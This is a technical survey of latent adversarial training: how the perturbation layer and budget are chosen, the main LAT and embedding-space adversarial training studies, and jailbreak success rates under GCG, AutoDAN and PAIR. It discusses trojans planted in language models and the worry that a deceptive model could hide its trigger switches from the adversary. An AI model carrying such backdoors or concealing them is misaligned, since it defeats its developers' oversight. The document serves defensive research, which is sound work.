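# Layer choice, perturbation budget and capability cost in latent adversarial training

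## How latent adversarial training works and what has to be chosen

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep giving the desired output while an adversary alters its internal activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for an image or a piece of text and passes to the next layer. The adversary is an algorithm that searches for the most damaging alteration within a size limit. Researchers have applied LAT to image classifiers and language models, usually to remove hidden behaviours or make safety training harder to get around.

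Latent adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training. In standard adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train the model to behave well on them. This fixes the failures they find, but it may not help with a failure whose trigger nobody can find. The standard example is a backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be any word, phrase or image patch that the person who planted the backdoor chose.

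*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an extreme case, credited to Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored at the time. An adversary would have to factor the number to write a triggering input, so adversarial training will never produce one. But the factors may be published one day and then appear in the deployed model's inputs. The same problem arises whenever checking a condition is easier than constructing an input that satisfies it. Hubinger, again following Christiano, proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a bad situation ("an input that contains X"), not produce it.

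*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a more direct relaxation, in which the adversary edits the model's activations. The RSA-2048 model must have some internal quantity that records whether the factors have appeared, and its bad behaviour depends on that quantity. The adversary can set it to indicate that the factors have appeared without factoring anything. Training then teaches the model to behave well even in that state.

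Readers of Jermyn's post raised two objections that still matter. The first is that if the switch is a single activation that has to become very large, an adversary limited to small changes cannot flip it directly. It would have to find many small changes earlier in the network, which might be as hard as factoring the number. Another reader asked why training would not push the network to hide its switches from the adversary. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists but hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn than concealment. Jermyn also concedes in the post that LAT comes too late for a model that has already become robustly deceptive.

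### The objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put the idea in the form that later work has used. Cut the network at one layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into an activation f(x), and the second part, g, turns that activation into an output. The adversary adds a vector δ, the perturbation, at the cut. Training then solves

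min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights of both parts, yᵢ is the desired output for example i, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from yᵢ. The adversary chooses each δᵢ to make the loss large, while training adjusts θ to keep it small despite those perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula, except that it adds δᵢ to the input xᵢ instead of to the output of f.

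The constraint limits the norm of δ, its length, to at most the perturbation budget ε. The subscript p specifies how to measure length. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, while the L∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. A perturbation with the entries 3 and 4 has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4.

Training against perturbed activations can help with triggers nobody knows. Let x′ be an image with a hidden trigger and x the same image without it. If f(x′) lies within ε of f(x), then δ = f(x′) − f(x) is one of the perturbations the adversary may use, and adding it to f(x) gives exactly f(x′). A model that gives the right output under every permitted δ therefore gives the right output on x′, even if nobody has found x′. If the two activations are further apart than ε, the argument fails. The argument also simplifies what happens in practice, because the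 search finds a damaging δ but not necessarily the worst one, and a trigger phrase in text adds words, so f(x′) and f(x) have different shapes. The converse does not hold, because many permitted perturbations lead to activations that no real input would produce.

Casper and colleagues give a second reason for attacking in the middle of the network. A network builds more compressed and abstract representations of its input from layer to layer, so one change to an activation may correspond to a concept that many different inputs could express. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same reason.

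Developers perturb a model's activations during training so that it behaves well on inputs they did not foresee, such as unknown triggers or new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). The method does not aim to protect a model from an attacker who can access its activations. Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude that attacker, and note that anyone who used latent attacks with such access would in effect be fine-tuning the model.

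In language models, the perturbation usually goes into the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one. These vectors make up the residual stream, and every layer reads them and adds its own output to them. For a text of s tokens and vectors of d numbers, f(x) is an s × d table, and δ has the same shape. A token's vector before the first layer is its embedding. Gradient methods cannot change a word slightly, so researchers who want something close to input attacks on text often perturb the embeddings instead. This is embedding-space adversarial training, the natural alternative to LAT.

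### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of examples, for which the network computes f(x). The adversary then searches for a perturbation δ while the weights stay fixed. It starts from an initial δ, often zero or a small random vector, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and moves δ a short way along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If δ now exceeds the budget ε, the algorithm shrinks it back. Under the L2 norm, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖, which cuts the length to ε and keeps the direction. Repeating the move and the correction gives projected gradient descent (PGD).

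Then the training algorithm holds δ fixed, runs the network with δ added at the cut, and updates the weights to lower the loss. The update changes layers both before and after the cut, because f(x) still feeds into the output. On the next batch, the adversary searches for a new δ against the updated weights.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a benign term to the loss to preserve general performance, computed on ordinary data without any perturbation. They use two versions of this term. The first trains the model to reproduce the answers in a dataset of harmless conversations. The second penalises the difference between the model's predictions on that data and those of a frozen copy of the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The choice can matter when the dataset's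 answers are worse than the model's own, because the first version trains the model towards those answers, while the second trains it to keep its original predictions. The objective of Casper and colleagues has no separate benign term, and the adversary perturbs the ordinary training examples themselves.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The adversary in the formula above is untargeted. It maximises the loss on the right output y, without steering the model towards any particular wrong output. A targeted adversary instead minimises L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ), the loss on a particular bad output ỹ. Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work, which Sheshadri and colleagues then took up.

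Refusal training shows the difference concretely. Each example consists of a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Writing P for the probability that the model assigns to an answer under the perturbation, the adversary minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

so that the harmful answer becomes likely and the refusal unlikely. With the same δ in place, the model's weights then move to minimise −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)), the same expression with the two answers swapped. Because the adversary and the model work with different answers, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the tokens of the request and leave those of the answer alone.

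Targeting requires the developer to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. A developer who suspects that a backdoor makes a model help criminals can supply examples of harmful text without knowing the trigger.

### The settings

Latent adversarial training requires choosing which layer or layers the adversary may perturb, how large the perturbation budget ε should be, how many search steps the adversary takes, and how large those steps are.

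Jermyn recognized early on that the first two decisions could make the method useless. Suppose the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill". An adversary that may alter the last layer can always force that output by pushing the activations towards the word, so the model learns nothing useful. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the adversary out of the last few layers. Perturbing the embeddings, at the other end of the network, is close to ordinary adversarial training. The useful layers lie in between, and Casper and colleagues report that LAT is sensitive to which of them is perturbed.

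With a perturbation budget of ε = 0, LAT reduces to plain fine-tuning, and with no limit the adversary always wins. Jermyn suggested limiting both the size of each change and how many activations change, for instance by letting the adversary change no more than 10% of a layer's activations. The later studies instead bound the perturbation's overall norm. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to lie between the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the batch.

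The number and size of the search steps can limit the perturbation more tightly than the budget ε does. An adversary that starts from zero and takes k steps of length η can move δ no further than k × η. Five steps of length 0.1, for example, move it at most 0.5, so a budget of 1 would have no effect. More steps make a stronger adversary for the same ε, but each one requires another forward and backward pass through g. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues give the number or size of their PGD steps when they describe their methods, which makes their budgets harder to compare.

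In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers with an early version of the method that did not search for perturbations. They stored the gradients that reached each block of layers during the previous batch, kept only the sign of each entry, multiplied it by ε and added the result to the activations of the current batch. This took almost no extra computation. Because the previous batch mostly contained pictures of other things, the perturbation tended to push each image towards a wrong class. They mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary test images, and robustness was a by-product. The safety researchers came to the idea with a different purpose. Casper and colleagues cite this paper for the technique and thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts.

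### The two main studies

Most of what is known about these settings comes from Casper and colleagues and from Sheshadri and colleagues. Both groups posted their papers in 2024 and published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT removes failures that do not appear in its training data. In each task, they planted eight trojans in a network by fine-tuning it on data that contained them, then fine-tuned it again on clean data using one of three methods: LAT, adversarial training on the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text), or random latent perturbations with the same norm as LAT's. The random perturbations served as a control to separate the effect of the adversary's search from the effect of noise.

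Their image task used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs. Four of the triggers were 64 × 64 pixel patches, and four were natural features already present in some pictures. Each led to a randomly chosen wrong label. LAT perturbed the activations after the last residual block, just before the network averages them. Besides the trojans, the tests included 18 kinds of image attack not used in training.

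The text classification experiment trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model, to recognise passages in which a person gets injured. The trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each copied 250 times into the training data, and LAT perturbed layer 3. The robustness test used passages that people had written to fool such a classifier. The text generation experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer chat model with 7 billion parameters, and LAT perturbed layer 4. The first round of fine-tuning mixed 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples with eight keywords, each followed by its own nonsense sentence. The second used 10,000 desirable examples only. This experiment was run on two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails, and measured how far the model had forgotten the undesirable text and the nonsense.

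The trojans in the two text tasks are memorised oddities, much milder than the deceptive switch Jermyn had in mind.

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to existing training methods for three purposes, always on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. To defend against jailbreaks, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the adversary at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They tested six attacks, from plain harmful requests to optimised strings of nonsense characters, and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the unwanted behaviour. They also measured general knowledge, conversational quality and willingness to answer harmless requests. In these experiments they always added LAT to embedding-space adversarial training. For Llama-2 they also trained a model with the embedding attack alone, so the effect of adding the latent attack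 can be measured. For Llama-3 they compared only with refusal training, so any difference combines the effects of the embedding and latent attacks.

The backdoor experiments used five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted keyword triggers that switch off harmlessness. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to push the model towards the worse answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models both ways without knowledge of the trigger, and again with approximate triggers that a red team reconstructed.

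In the unlearning experiments, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-chat and knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B. The adversary perturbs the activations so that the model reproduces the text it should forget, and the model is trained to resist this. The researchers also tested how easily the hazardous knowledge returned when they retrained the finished model on two examples for up to 20 iterations.

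Casper and colleagues trained with several values of the perturbation budget ε, tested each run at several points and plotted all the results. They compared methods by the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other tested model beats on both general performance and robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a range of budgets in every experiment, but they used the results to choose one, and their main tables show the models trained with it.

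## How the perturbation budget is measured and what a larger one buys

A perturbation budget of ε = 6 can allow a very strong adversary or a very weak one, depending on which norm ε limits, whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt, and how large the unperturbed activations are.

### What the number refers to

Each token vector in Llama-2-7B-chat has 4,096 entries. An L∞ limit of 0.1 lets every entry change by up to 0.1, and changing them all by the full amount gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. An L∞ limit of 6 would allow an L2 norm of up to 384. The language-model studies in this section all limit the L2 norm, so comparing their budgets doesn't require converting between norms, but two other sources of confusion remain.

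For a prompt of s tokens, the perturbation δ is a table with s rows, and a developer can limit the length of either each row or the whole table. Squared lengths add up across rows, so a limit of ε per token allows the whole table to reach a length of ε√s, which is 60 for 100 tokens and ε = 6. If the limit of 6 applies to the whole table instead, an adversary that spreads its changes evenly can move each token by only 0.6, and this amount shrinks as prompts get longer. The adversary could still move a single token by the full 6, so the two rules differ most for attacks that change many tokens at once.

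Sheshadri and colleagues write their constraint as ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, where δᵢ is the perturbation for example i. Read literally, this bound applies to the perturbation across the whole prompt, but they do not say so explicitly. They also do not report the ε values their sweeps selected, so readers cannot reconstruct their budgets from the paper alone.

A budget can also be absolute, meaning a fixed length, or relative, meaning a share of some typical length, such as 5% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Relative budgets transfer better between models. If one model's embeddings are three times as long as another's, an absolute budget of 0.05 is a third as large relative to the first model's embeddings, while a 5% budget is proportionally the same for both. The developer still has to choose which average to use, and for hidden layers that average can change as training updates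 the weights.

### The same budget at different depths

The difference between absolute and relative budgets matters even within one model, because activations usually get longer with depth. When a layer's output is perpendicular to the existing residual stream vector, their squared lengths add, so a vector of length 10 plus an output of length 5 gives a vector of length √125, or about 11.2. Outputs that point the same way as the existing vector lengthen it faster.

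The table below applies one absolute budget, ε = 6 per token, at the four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues attacked in their jailbreak experiments. The activation lengths are invented round numbers.

| Layer | Activation length (illustrative) | ε = 6 as a share of it | Largest change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 60% | 37° |
| 16 | 20 | 30% | 17° |
| 24 | 40 | 15% | 9° |
| 30 | 60 | 10% | 6° |

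The perturbation's size relative to the activation matters because Llama-type models rescale the residual stream vector to a standard size before each layer processes it. The layer's input therefore depends mainly on the vector's direction, and the same δ changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. Anyone who compares layers at one absolute ε may be comparing a strong attack on an early layer with a weak attack on a late one. Separate limits for each layer, which Sheshadri and colleagues used, solve this only if the limits grow with the activations. A finer correction would also scale the limit by direction, since activations vary much more along some directions than others.

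Even a relative budget does not make layers fully comparable, because an early perturbation passes through more layers, which can amplify or dampen it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that depth mattered when they used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces a fixed random vector at a chosen layer. They got the best results with the adversary one layer before that point. When they moved it one layer earlier still, they needed a smaller ε, because otherwise the adversary prevented the model from unlearning. Smaller activation norms and amplification in the extra layer may each be part of the reason, but their experiment does not separate the two.

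In the same experiment, the random vector that RMU trains towards has an L2 norm of 6.5, so a perturbation of length 6 on one token would be nearly as long.

### When the search is the real limit

As noted earlier, short search steps can keep the adversary from reaching its budget. Suppose the search starts from zero and takes 16 steps, each of which changes every entry of δ by at most 0.001. No entry can then move by more than 0.016. In 4,096 dimensions, the perturbation of one token has an L2 norm of at most

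16 × 0.001 × √4,096 = 1.024

A per-token budget of 2, 6 or 20 would never limit the perturbation, so a sweep over these values would give the same result each time, apart from random variation. A developer could easily but mistakenly conclude that the model is insensitive to the budget.

If the limit of 6 applies to the whole prompt, the same steps can exceed it. The perturbation of a 100-token prompt can reach 1.024 × √100 = 10.24, and the limit can take effect for any prompt of 35 tokens or more.

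The arithmetic also depends on how the optimiser uses the value 0.001. If it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly 0.001 per step. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry's step using recent gradients, typically moves entries by a similar amount. If the algorithm instead scales the whole step to an L2 length of 0.001, 16 steps move the token by at most 0.016, which is 64 times less. With raw gradients, the distance depends on how large the gradients are.

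If a search starts at a random point on the edge of the budget and takes very short steps, the final perturbation has full length but is mostly noise. Clipping, such as the limits Casper and colleagues put on the perturbed activations, can shorten the perturbation.

These figures are an example and do not describe any published run of LAT. To tell whether the budget or the search limited the adversary in the runs of Sheshadri and colleagues, a reader would need to get the optimiser, step size and starting point from the released code. A developer running new experiments can find out more easily by comparing the length of δ with ε at the end of each search.

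In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), the adversary perturbs token embeddings. It starts from zero and takes ten steps of L2 length 0.01 per token. The steps total 0.1, twice the budget of 0.05. Fu and Wang also tried budgets of up to 0.1. If they kept the same steps, the adversary could reach the limit of the largest budget only when all ten steps pointed in the same direction.

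### Budgets for token embeddings

Work on embedding-space adversarial training shows more clearly what a given budget achieves. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained against small changes to its embeddings would also resist text jailbreaks. R2D2, an earlier method that trained directly against text attacks, needed 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to compute one adversarial example, compared with 20 for an embedding attack.

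Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two training algorithms. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) resembles the refusal training described earlier, including its benign term on ordinary conversations, but it uses one fixed refusal and perturbs only the prompt's embeddings. Their second algorithm, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. Write c for the refusal, r for the harmful answer, P for the trained model's probability under attack, and P₀ for the original model's probability without an attack. CAPO computes

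h = log( P(c) / P₀(c) ) − log( P(r) / P₀(r) )

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The setting β fixes how far the model should shift towards refusal. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means that the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A smaller β demands a larger shift, so β also affects how strongly the training changes the model, separately from ε.

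The budget, ε, was an L2 limit on each token's perturbation, expressed relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. In the main text, ε is 0.05 for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. The appendix lists 0.3 for CAT on both smaller models and 0.05 for CAPO on Phi-3-mini. Xhonneux and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so some of these budgets are uncertain by a factor of two or three.

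The adversary took ten steps using only the signs of the gradient. The listed step size for the 7B models is 0.0001. If it is in raw units, a token's embedding, which has 4,096 entries, could move by at most 10 × 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.064. A budget of 5% of the average embedding length would then limit the search only if that average was below 1.28, and Xhonneux and colleagues do not report the average.

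They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with three main attacks. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training.

| Model and method | ε | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 0.05 | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
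| Mistral-7B, CAT | 0.05 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 0.075 | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 0.1 or 0.3 | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 0.1 | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 0.1 or 0.3 | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0.1 or 0.05 | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |

Small embedding perturbations clearly protected against text attacks, though less reliably against PAIR. The two Phi-3-mini rows show that ε alone does not determine the result. CAPO stopped PAIR completely while CAT had no effect on it, and if the appendix is right, CAPO used a sixth of CAT's budget. CAPO also trained for 20 passes over its data, compared with CAT's five, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

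Two further tests, in which Xhonneux and colleagues used the CAPO loss without any attack, help separate the adversary's contribution from the rest of the training. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by the same amount on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request out of 40 in each case, so the protection came from the perturbations.

Another experiment replaced the ten steps with a single step as large as ε. On Gemma, this cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but benchmark scores were slightly lower. The 10-point gap is only four requests, but it suggests that one large step can be enough.

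To test the effect of a larger budget, ε, Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and also varying β. They measured robustness by the loss that the GCG attack reached, with a higher loss meaning a less successful attack. They report that a larger ε makes the model more robust but lowers its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At the extreme, a model was very robust but had no measurable general performance.

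The appendix describes the opposite trend, with GCG's loss falling from about 14.9 to almost 0 and the MMLU score rising from 0 to 0.39 as ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text is probably right. Gemma scored 0.389 on MMLU before this training, so the models that score 0.39 were most likely trained against the weakest adversary.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, which suggests that embedding attacks could substitute for text attacks in testing and use less compute. But their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four models. With no limit on perturbation size, the embedding attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

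Each point on such a curve requires a separate training run, because the budget can't be changed after training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with defences that alter a model's activations while it runs, and whose strength the operator can change at any time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own adjustable method was about as safe as LAT and preserved considerably more general performance. On Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, LAT's peak safety was higher than that method's, but LAT offered only one fixed trade-off between safety and general performance. If all four models were trained with the same absolute budget, the relative budget was different for each.

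### A theory of why a larger budget helps

Xhonneux and colleagues showed that training on embeddings protects against text attacks, but did not explain why. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changes to its weights.

The analysis replaces text with a simpler problem. Each prompt contains N example points with their answers, followed by a new point whose answer the model must predict. The answers follow a linear rule, y = w · x, with a new random w for every prompt, so the model must work out the rule from the examples. The model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear parts, and a matrix W first turns each point into an embedding. During training, the adversary may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary moves the last M examples, rather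 than their embeddings, by up to ρ each, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix at the end of a prompt.

Fu and Wang prove that the error under this second attack is at most

C × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where C collects factors that do not depend on ε. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches its input along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. Since ε appears only in the denominator, the bound falls as the training budget grows. Once ε is much larger than σ_min, doubling it divides the first term by about 16. This links the two kinds of attack, because a budget in embedding space limits the damage from changes to the input.

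The bound also depends on how evenly W stretches its inputs. With two singular values of 1 and a budget of 1, the fraction is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1. With the same budget and singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same average, it is 5.125 / 1.0625, or about 4.8. Large singular values raise the numerator and a small one lowers the denominator, so the bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small.

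The formula also gives a reason to measure ε relative to the size of the embeddings. Doubling every singular value doubles the length of every embedding and changes the fraction exactly as halving ε would.

The proof relies on several simplifications. Fu and Wang solve a substitute training problem whose loss is an upper bound on the real one, and they assume a special weight initialization and continuous gradient descent. They also require that the embedding have no more dimensions than the input. Language models arguably meet this condition, since they compress a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions, but they have many nonlinear layers and do not predict numbers from a linear rule. The theory also covers only perturbations of the embeddings, not attacks on later layers such as layer 8 or layer 16.

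Another gap in the proof is that it finds the best attention weights for a given matrix W, treating a term that contains W as a constant, although training can change W too. In the substitute problem, longer embeddings would lower the loss by making a fixed ε smaller relative to the embeddings. A model could therefore reduce its loss by lengthening its embeddings instead of learning to withstand the perturbations.

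The theory's most important omission for anyone choosing a budget is a separate measure of general performance. In Fu and Wang's solution, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, if W stays the same. The constant in the bound is the average squared size of the right answer, which is twice the error of a model that always answers zero, because their definition of error halves the squared difference. A reader therefore cannot tell from the bound whether a model resists attacks or has stopped using its prompt. The nearest equivalent in a chat model would be refusing every request.

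The bound is loose enough that it can fall even when the error does not. If ρ is zero, meaning that nobody attacks at test time, the bound still falls as ε grows. But for a given W, training without an adversary already gives the lowest error on unattacked prompts, so a larger ε cannot reduce it further.

### Testing the theory on language models

Fu and Wang turned the result about singular values into a training method, embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT). It adds to the CAT loss a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their average. They tested it on six language models with a per-token budget of 0.05. They describe this budget as an absolute L2 length, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues set their 0.05 relative to the average embedding length, so the two budgets are equal only if that average is 1.

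The table shows GCG's success rate on 100 harmful requests, averaged over five attempts each. It also shows a win rate, which measures general performance as the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
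| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT kept much more of Vicuna's general performance with a small loss of robustness, and made Llama-2 more robust at almost the same win rate. It was worse overall on Llama-3.1, where the win rate fell by a further 16 points and the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

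It is unclear how much the penalty on singular values contributed. Fu and Wang weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve more of the model's general performance. They report no run with the lower weight and no penalty. They were surprised to find no steady trend in the results when they varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0. They suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, evens out such differences by rescaling gradients. The penalty did make the singular values more even, but perhaps not enough to make a difference.

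How hard CAT pushes a model depends on its loss cut-offs as well as on the budget. Xhonneux and colleagues included these cut-offs to remove almost all of the adversarial loss's effect once the model refuses reliably enough. Fu and Wang loosened them so that they would take effect sooner. With ε unchanged, Vicuna's win rate under CAT rose from 23.6% to 36.7%.

Fu and Wang trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 with seven perturbation budgets ε between 0 and 0.1. As ε grew, Vicuna's general performance fell rapidly under CAT, while ER-CAT preserved more of it at similar robustness. On Qwen2.5, CAT's results depended strongly on ε and ER-CAT's less so, and ER-CAT was more robust than CAT in most cases where ε exceeded 0.02. They call these results preliminary.

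## Why an adversary that is too strong creates unrealistic states

A larger perturbation budget ε can make a model more robust, but it also lets the adversary push activations further from any that a real input produces. An activation that no real input would produce is an unrealistic state, also called off-manifold because researchers picture real activations as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, inside a much larger space. Using these states can waste training and teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

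### Which activations inputs can produce

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation per token at a given layer, and no prompt can produce the remaining points in activation space.

Activation steering adds one fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about the model, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation of any prompt is zero. A specially chosen vector can force a match at one token, but the match breaks at the next. When the researchers searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models, the activations of the best candidates were still far from the steered ones.

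The proof concerns exact equality, so by its standard nearly every perturbed activation is unrealistic, even at ε = 0.001. But a network's output changes continuously with its activations, so a state very close to a reachable one gives nearly the same output. In practice, it matters how far a perturbed activation lies from the reachable ones and whether later layers process it differently.

The permitted perturbations form a ball around the real activation. A larger ball adds states further from that activation, and few directions lead towards other realistic states. Suppose that real activations near some point vary along only 100 of 4,096 directions (an invented figure). A perturbation of length 5 in a random direction then has, on average, 2.4% of its squared length along these 100 directions. This means it moves the activation about 0.8 units along them and 4.9 units in the remaining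 directions, away from realistic states.

Adversaries don't choose directions at random, but in image classifiers they also tend to leave the surface of realistic images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of letters from 1,000 fonts using known transformations, which let them find the nearest realistic image to any attacked one. The nearest was almost always the original, so nearly the whole perturbation pointed away from the realistic images. But they attacked pixels, and hidden activations may behave differently.

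### How models respond to states far from real ones

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested what an adversary can do with no limit on the size of its perturbation. The adversary changed the activations of the first few tokens of a random text, just after the embedding layer, to make the model continue with a chosen string of random tokens. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, changing one token's activation could dictate the next 24 tokens with a 50% success rate. In Pythia-1.4B, it could dictate about 128, or one output token for every 16 entries of the activation. An attack on Pythia-70M that replaced input tokens instead had to replace about eight to dictate one output token.

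These changes affect few tokens and entries, but their L2 norm may be very large. The search took up to 300 steps with the Adam optimiser at a step size of 0.1, enough to move each entry by roughly 30. Moving all 512 entries of a Pythia-70M activation that far gives an L2 distance of about 680. Fort left size-limited attacks to future work, so the experiments do not show at what ε an adversary becomes too strong.

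A perturbation that makes a model produce a particular random string must supply the information about which tokens to produce, because the model has no hidden tendency to produce that string. In refusal training, a targeted adversary with too large a budget could similarly write a harmful answer into the activations of a request, whether or not any prompt could elicit that answer. The model would then learn to resist perturbations that supply the text of an answer, which is not how jailbreaks work. Jermyn raised a similar objection to perturbing the last layer, and a large enough budget creates the same problem earlier in the network.

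More recent studies have measured smaller departures from real activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with two kinds of realistic-looking fakes in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They drew one kind from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. They made the other by shuffling each entry separately across real activations, so every value had occurred in practice but the combinations had not.

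Real activations usually grew moderately longer as they passed through a block of layers, while the Gaussian fakes shrank at many layers. A simple threshold on this growth separated the two almost perfectly at each model's best layer, with scores from 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). After more layers, the fakes began to grow at nearly the same rate as real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move an unusual state back towards normal ones.

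Error correction would make real activations resistant to small perturbations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim observed this resistance in six language models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They rotated an activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, while larger ones pushed the activation off what they call a plateau. The rotation needed depended on the direction. Directions that represented a concept such as gender or wealth had stronger effects than mixtures of two such directions, but the difference was small. Their fitted exponent of about 2.3 implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a perturbation only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Differences across all directions were much greater, with the most responsive changing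 the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive.

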